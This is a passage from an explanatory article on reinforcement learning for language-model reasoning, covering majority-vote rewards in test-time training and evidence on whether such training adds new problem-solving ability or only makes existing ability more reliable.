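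R1-Zero's base model may also have been trained on chains of thought from other models. DeepSeek says the base model's training data contained many examples of reasoning, and that some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. To check whether the method worked without material from reasoning models, the researchers applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released a month before o1-preview. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-trained version. Copying from o1 is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, but Qwen's training data could still have included step-by-step answers from older chat models.

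DeepSeek used prompted chains of reasoning in training R1. It gave an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, worked examples to make it write short chains for sums such as 1 + 1, and prompted it for reasoning on some tasks outside mathematics and code. DeepSeek describes its filter for correct solutions as rejection sampling, a general technique, so the filter's similarity to STaR does not show that it came from STaR.

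OpenAI has disclosed much less about o1. When it announced the model in 2024, it said that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught o1 to use its chain of thought productively, and that accuracy rose with more training and with more time to think. It did not disclose the algorithm, the reward or the training data. The announcement suggests that o1's training resembled R1's, but does not show whether OpenAI trained o1 on prompted chains or on solutions chosen by a vote.

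### When the majority answer is the reward

Reinforcement learning on correct answers needs an answer key. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the key with a majority vote. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without seeing their answers. For each question, the model writes 64 solutions and a program finds the most common answer, y. The reward for a solution with answer a is

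R(a) = 1 if a = y, and 0 otherwise.

GRPO then updates the model using 32 of the solutions. Later votes come from the updated model, so the rewards can improve as the model does. These are some of the results before and after training, with one sample per question.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
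| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark, it also improved on the others, so memorising test answers cannot explain all of the gain. Some trained models became more accurate with one sample than the original models had been with a majority vote.

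Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, explain that a model can do better than the votes that trained it because wrong answers are often scattered. Suppose three of ten solutions share a wrong answer, two are correct, and the other five each give a different wrong answer. The vote wrongly rewards the first three and fails to reward the two correct solutions, but it rightly gives the other five nothing. Half of the rewards are therefore right even though the voted answer is wrong. If eight solutions share one wrong answer and two are correct, all ten rewards are wrong.

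Voting may have produced only small gains on GPQA Diamond partly because wrong answers often agree with each other. The questions have only four options, and Althoubi found that wrong answers agreed much more often there than on AIME. Many of the questions also require specialist knowledge, which a model cannot acquire by voting.

### When the most common answer is wrong

In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons a vote can give a wrong answer. The sample may be too small to reveal the model's most likely answer, or that answer may itself be wrong. Taking more samples fixes the first problem, but in the second case it makes the vote more likely to select the wrong answer.

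When training rewards the majority answer and that answer is wrong, the model gives it more often, which makes it even more likely to win the next vote. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked this process problem by problem in three models. Before training, the models could reliably solve 44.5% of the problems in AIME 2025 and MATH-500 combined. After training, they did worse on 21.6% of the problems and had newly learned to solve only 0.7%.

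The damage was greatest in the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B. On the MATH-500 problems it ended up getting wrong, the correct answer received about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none in the final third. The model rarely recovered on a problem after a wrong majority had formed. Qwen3-4B, a stronger model, got worse on only 0.8% of the MATH-500 problems.

Average accuracy can hide these losses because the model becomes more consistent on other problems. But the figures Lin and colleagues report for Llama are hard to reconcile. It got worse on 53.8% of MATH-500 problems, while its overall accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. If accuracy on all the worsened problems had fallen to zero, overall accuracy could not have exceeded 46.2%, so either many of the losses were partial or the reported score comes from an earlier point in training.

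Lin and colleagues found a warning sign of falling accuracy that can be detected without an answer key. Early in training, the majority answer to a contested question often changes from one step to the next. These changes become rare as a majority forms, before average accuracy falls. Their method weakens the reward while the majority is unstable, gives a small reward to common minority answers, and skips some updates once a contested question has settled. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 45.5% accuracy on four benchmarks with this method, compared with 42.3% with the plain majority vote.

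### Alternatives to a plain count

If training rewards only the most common answer, and a wrong answer has seven votes while the correct one has four, the correct solutions get no reward. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Huang and Li, 2026) describes a method that gives every reasonably common answer some reward. The amount depends on the answer's share of the samples and the model's confidence, with a bonus for confident minority answers. Across five benchmarks, the method beat majority voting by an average of 2.6 points on one small model and 2.0 on another.

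Mehrish and Vascon's CoRE looks for a group of solutions that support each other. It links solutions with the same answer, and makes a link stronger when their reasoning is similar and the model wrote them with high confidence. A smaller group can outweigh the most common answer, but only if its links are much stronger. For example, if 8 solutions are correct and 24 share a wrong answer, the links among the correct ones must be about (24 − 1)/(8 − 1), or 3.3, times as strong.

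A comparison of CoRE with the plain vote covered 42 model-benchmark pairs, using seven models and three training runs for each setting. CoRE raised accuracy by an average of 21.7 points over the untrained models, and the plain vote raised it by 20.4, so counting votes was enough for most of the improvement. The 42 pairs are not fully independent, because two of the benchmarks are subsets of MATH-500.

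The difference averaged 1.3 points but was larger where the samples disagreed. On GPQA Diamond, training with the plain vote lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 2.3 points, while CoRE raised it by 5.2. Weighting votes by confidence alone raised it by 12.7, but did slightly worse than CoRE across the mathematics-trained models as a whole.

CoRE depends on the model assigning higher confidence to correct solutions than to wrong ones, and Mehrish and Vascon acknowledge that it can fail when the model assigns high confidence to a wrong answer. Althoubi's results suggest that this is a risk for reasoning models, since weighting their votes by confidence did not improve accuracy. When most samples give the same wrong answer and the model's confidence in it is high, a training program cannot reliably detect the mistake from the samples alone. It needs outside information, such as an answer key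 or a test that the solution must pass.

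## Did that training add new ability or make existing ability more reliable?

Even with a perfect answer key, outcome-based reinforcement learning can reward only solutions the model writes. Some researchers conclude that this training makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve and adds little else. Others think it can also enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

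The two views predict different results for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If training only makes a model more reliable, pass@1 should rise while pass@k at a large k stays about the same, or falls because the model no longer produces unusual approaches. If training adds ability, pass@k should rise at large k too.

Suppose a model solves problem A in 2% of its attempts and problem B in 1%. After training, it solves A in 60% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rises from 1.5% to 30%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model has a 99% chance of solving A and a 92% chance of solving B, an average of about 96%, while the trained model averages 50%.

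### Base models catch up after many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of reversal in open models. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six mathematics benchmarks, drawing 128 to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. The same happened on programming problems and on mathematics problems with images, where most of the starting models already had instruction training.

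The trained models also solved few problems that the original models had missed. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one group of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the original model had not.

Yue and colleagues also tracked Qwen2.5-7B during training on olympiad-level problems. These are its scores on problems it had not trained on.

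| Training steps | Olympiad problems, pass@1 (%) | Olympiad problems, pass@256 (%) | MATH-500, pass@1 (%) | MATH-500, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Training raised pass@1 substantially but raised pass@256 little or not at all. The evidence that training reduces what a model can solve is weaker. After 150 steps, pass@256 on MATH-500 was one point higher than before training, and models trained with each of the six reinforcement learning algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared scored slightly above the base model on that measure. Pass@256 fell mainly with longer training.

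Trained models write less varied solutions, which could explain why they score lower than base models at large k. When the researchers raised a trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

Learning from a stronger model had a different effect. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on solutions from R1, did better than its base model at both small and large k. Its training data included solutions that the base model might never have produced.

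### Problems that training fixed

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) covers 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding before training and right afterwards. The researchers sampled 64 solutions to each problem from the original model. Its pass@k was 23.5% with one sample, 78% with eight and 100% with 64, so it could already solve all 29. This is an easy test for the view that training makes existing ability more reliable, because the original model was right in nearly a quarter of its attempts.

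Much of the early gain in their experiments came from the format of the answers. The reward required the model to put its answer inside a particular marker. Short training raised the accuracy of a similar small model from 5.0% to 17.5% when answers needed the marker, but only from 27.5% to 30.8% when correct answers counted with or without it. Another 2,000 training steps raised the second measure from 30.0% to 40.8%. This is a real improvement in accuracy, but it doesn't show that the model had been unable to solve the newly solved problems before.

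Worked examples in the prompt produced some of the same gains as training. On GSM8K, they raised a base model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, and the trained model scored 76.0% without examples. On MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, well short of the trained model's 61.4%.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

A trained model can also score higher because it finishes more of its answers within the token limit. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, separated this effect from the others in 20 trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Yang compared each with the model it started from, which was already a reasoning model, and divided the change in pass@1 into three parts:

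- Finishing is the change from completing more or fewer answers within the limit.
- Reliability is the change in how often completed answers are correct.
- Reach is the score on problems where the starting model completed eight answers and got all of them wrong, minus the same figure with the two models swapped.

Suppose a starting model finishes 60% of its answers and gets 80% of those right, for an accuracy of 48%. After training, it finishes 90% and gets 82% of those right, for an accuracy of 73.8%. If training didn't change the model's reach, finishing more answers accounts for 24.6 points of the 25.8-point gain (0.30 × 0.82), and greater reliability on finished answers accounts for the other 1.2 points (0.60 × 0.02).

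With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change came from finishing more answers. Raising the limit often removed the difference. On problems where the trained models did better at 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and the starting models scored 44%, but the starting models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens. In the 16 comparisons where the starting model already finished nearly all its answers within the limit used in training, reliability on physics problems always rose, by an average of 3.2 points.

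Reach rose by at most 2.1 points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. The starting model solved the problem in 87 of these cases when given 56 more attempts. In others, the difference between the models disappeared when they answered again, or was due to the form of the answer. The difference remained in only five cases.

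Yang's definition tends to make reach small because it excludes any problem on which the starting model left even one of its eight answers unfinished. Excluded problems that the starting model never got right accounted for between a tenth and a third of the total gain. Even with 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved fewer than half of these problems that the trained models had solved.

### Which decisions does the trained model make differently?

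Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B-Base and its trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems. They used the trained model's choice at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models' most likely next tokens differed, and the base model for the rest.

| Method | Accuracy with one sample (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| Same start, with the base model's top token wherever the two differ | 14.7 |
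| Trained model's top token wherever the two differ | 18.4 |
| Trained model | 19.3 |

The tokens borrowed from the trained model recovered about 90% of the gain from training and nearly doubled the average length of the base model's solutions. "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, accounted for about a third of the gain. In a set of successful solutions, three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, but some started a check. For example, after one solution added 404 and 405, the trained model supplied "Wait", and the next step was to check whether something had been counted twice. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered the base model's accuracy to 4.5%, so the benefit depends on where the word appears.

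With 256 samples, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems, the trained model 61.4% and the combination 67.5%. The trained model's decisions can therefore help solve more problems than it solves alone with the same number of samples. But the combination uses both models at every step, so this result doesn't prove that training created solutions the base model could never write.

### Can training extend what a model solves?

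If a model solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts, fewer than 1% of GRPO's groups of eight solutions contain a correct one, so training on that problem has almost no effect. If outside help raises the success rate to 20%, about 83% of groups contain both right and wrong solutions, and the model can learn from them.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a training method around this idea in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They sample the model 256 times on each problem to find problems it rarely or never solves, then fine-tune it on a teacher model's solutions to 20 to 43 of those problems. Next, they apply ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. They run this cycle three times.

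Across five starting models, the method raised average pass@256 on AIME and MATH-500 by 9.8 points, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. The starting models had left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. After the new training, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that they had solved before. Chance alone would produce similar numbers of gains and losses, so this is good evidence of a real change.

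Cai and colleagues' result is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning itself. They did not test models trained only on the teacher's solutions, so those solutions may have produced much of the gain, as R1's solutions did for the model that Yue and colleagues tested. Some of the starting scores also look too low. Qwen3-8B scored 20.3% on MATH-500 with one sample, whereas Althoubi measured 84.4% for the same model with thinking off. A short token limit or an unsuitable prompt could explain the low score, and training may have partly corrected for that problem. Cai and colleagues do not state their token limit.

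Longer training might also help. A 2025 paper on a method called ProRL reported that prolonged reinforcement learning expanded the set of problems a model could solve. Yang tested a later version, trained for 3,000 steps, which produced two of the five physics successes that held up. Its reach would be 6.7 points if problems with some unfinished answers counted as unsolved. However, among the 16 models with a known number of training steps, longer training had almost no correlation with greater reach.

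A third possibility is that models learn to combine skills they already have. For example, a model that can apply two functions separately might learn to apply one to the result of the other. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (Liu, Qian and Chen, 2026) cites work by Lifan Yuan and others, who found that models learned combinations they had not seen on artificial tasks.

Better reliability is hard to distinguish from new ability when a problem combines skills. Suppose a model gets each step of a problem right half the time, independently of the others. It solves a five-step problem in about 3% of attempts, so 256 samples will almost certainly include a success. It solves a 20-step problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate per step to 95%, it solves the 20-step problem 36% of the time. Judged by pass@256, which checks whether any of 256 samples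 is correct, the model would seem to have become more reliable on the short problem and gained a new ability on the long one, even though the training improved the same skill.

### How much can pass@k tell us?

The more attempts a model gets, the more likely it is to guess a correct answer by luck. One random guess at an AIME answer has a 0.1% chance of being right, but 1,024 independent guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer. Yue and colleagues therefore repeated their 2024 AIME test without 12 problems that looked guessable, and found a similar pattern. Their programming results are also hard to explain by luck, because a program has to pass every test.

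They also read the correct solutions to problems that the models seldom solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. Most of these successes were therefore not pure luck, but the AIME sample is very small.

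Judging a chain of thought is difficult even for a careful reader. One base-model solution that Yue and colleagues present as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then subtracts 805 instead of 905, so the two errors cancel and it reaches the correct answer of 73. The model found a workable method, but without the second error its answer would have been wrong.

Repeated failure also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. Cai and colleagues calculate that a model that fails 256 independent attempts could still have a success rate as high as about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. After only eight failures, by the same calculation, the rate could be as high as 31%, which is why Yang's additional samples mattered so much. Success after a very large number of attempts is weak evidence of ability too. Yue and colleagues note that even random tokens would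 eventually spell out a correct solution, so pass@k is informative only when k is a number of attempts that someone could realistically make.

### From small models to frontier systems

The largest models in these experiments had 32 billion parameters. Outside researchers cannot repeat the comparisons on frontier systems because the developers do not release the base models. Results from small models may also not hold for larger ones. In Yang's tests, four of the five trained models with at least 7 billion parameters had greater reach than any smaller one, although a strict grading program accounted for part of the difference. Yang does not conclude whether reach grows with size.

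In 2026, frontier systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades. The proofs do not show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because larger base models, solutions from other models, software tools and long searches could also have helped. A long proof needs many correct steps in a row, so a base model would be very unlikely to write one in a few hundred attempts. The results from small models therefore do not set a limit on what training can achieve.

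### One success in many attempts

A correct answer that appears once in 50 attempts is much less useful to a user than one that appears on the first attempt. The user has to pay for the other attempts and pick out the right answer, and a majority vote will usually fail to find it when only 2% of the samples are correct. Liu and colleagues point out that many applications use only one response.

Researchers tested whether training could remove the need to search through several responses. They selected logic questions that Llama 3.1 8B failed at first but solved at least once in eight samples, then fine-tuned it on those solutions. Its accuracy on new questions, with one response to each, rose from 50.3% to 62.6%. The same amount of training on questions it had solved at the first attempt raised accuracy only to 55.8%.

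The benefit of training depended on how many failures the search could correct. With extra samples, Qwen2.5-7B solved only about 2% more of the test questions, and training raised its accuracy by 0.3 points. When Liu and colleagues instead trained models on correct answers to problems that the search had not solved, accuracy fell.
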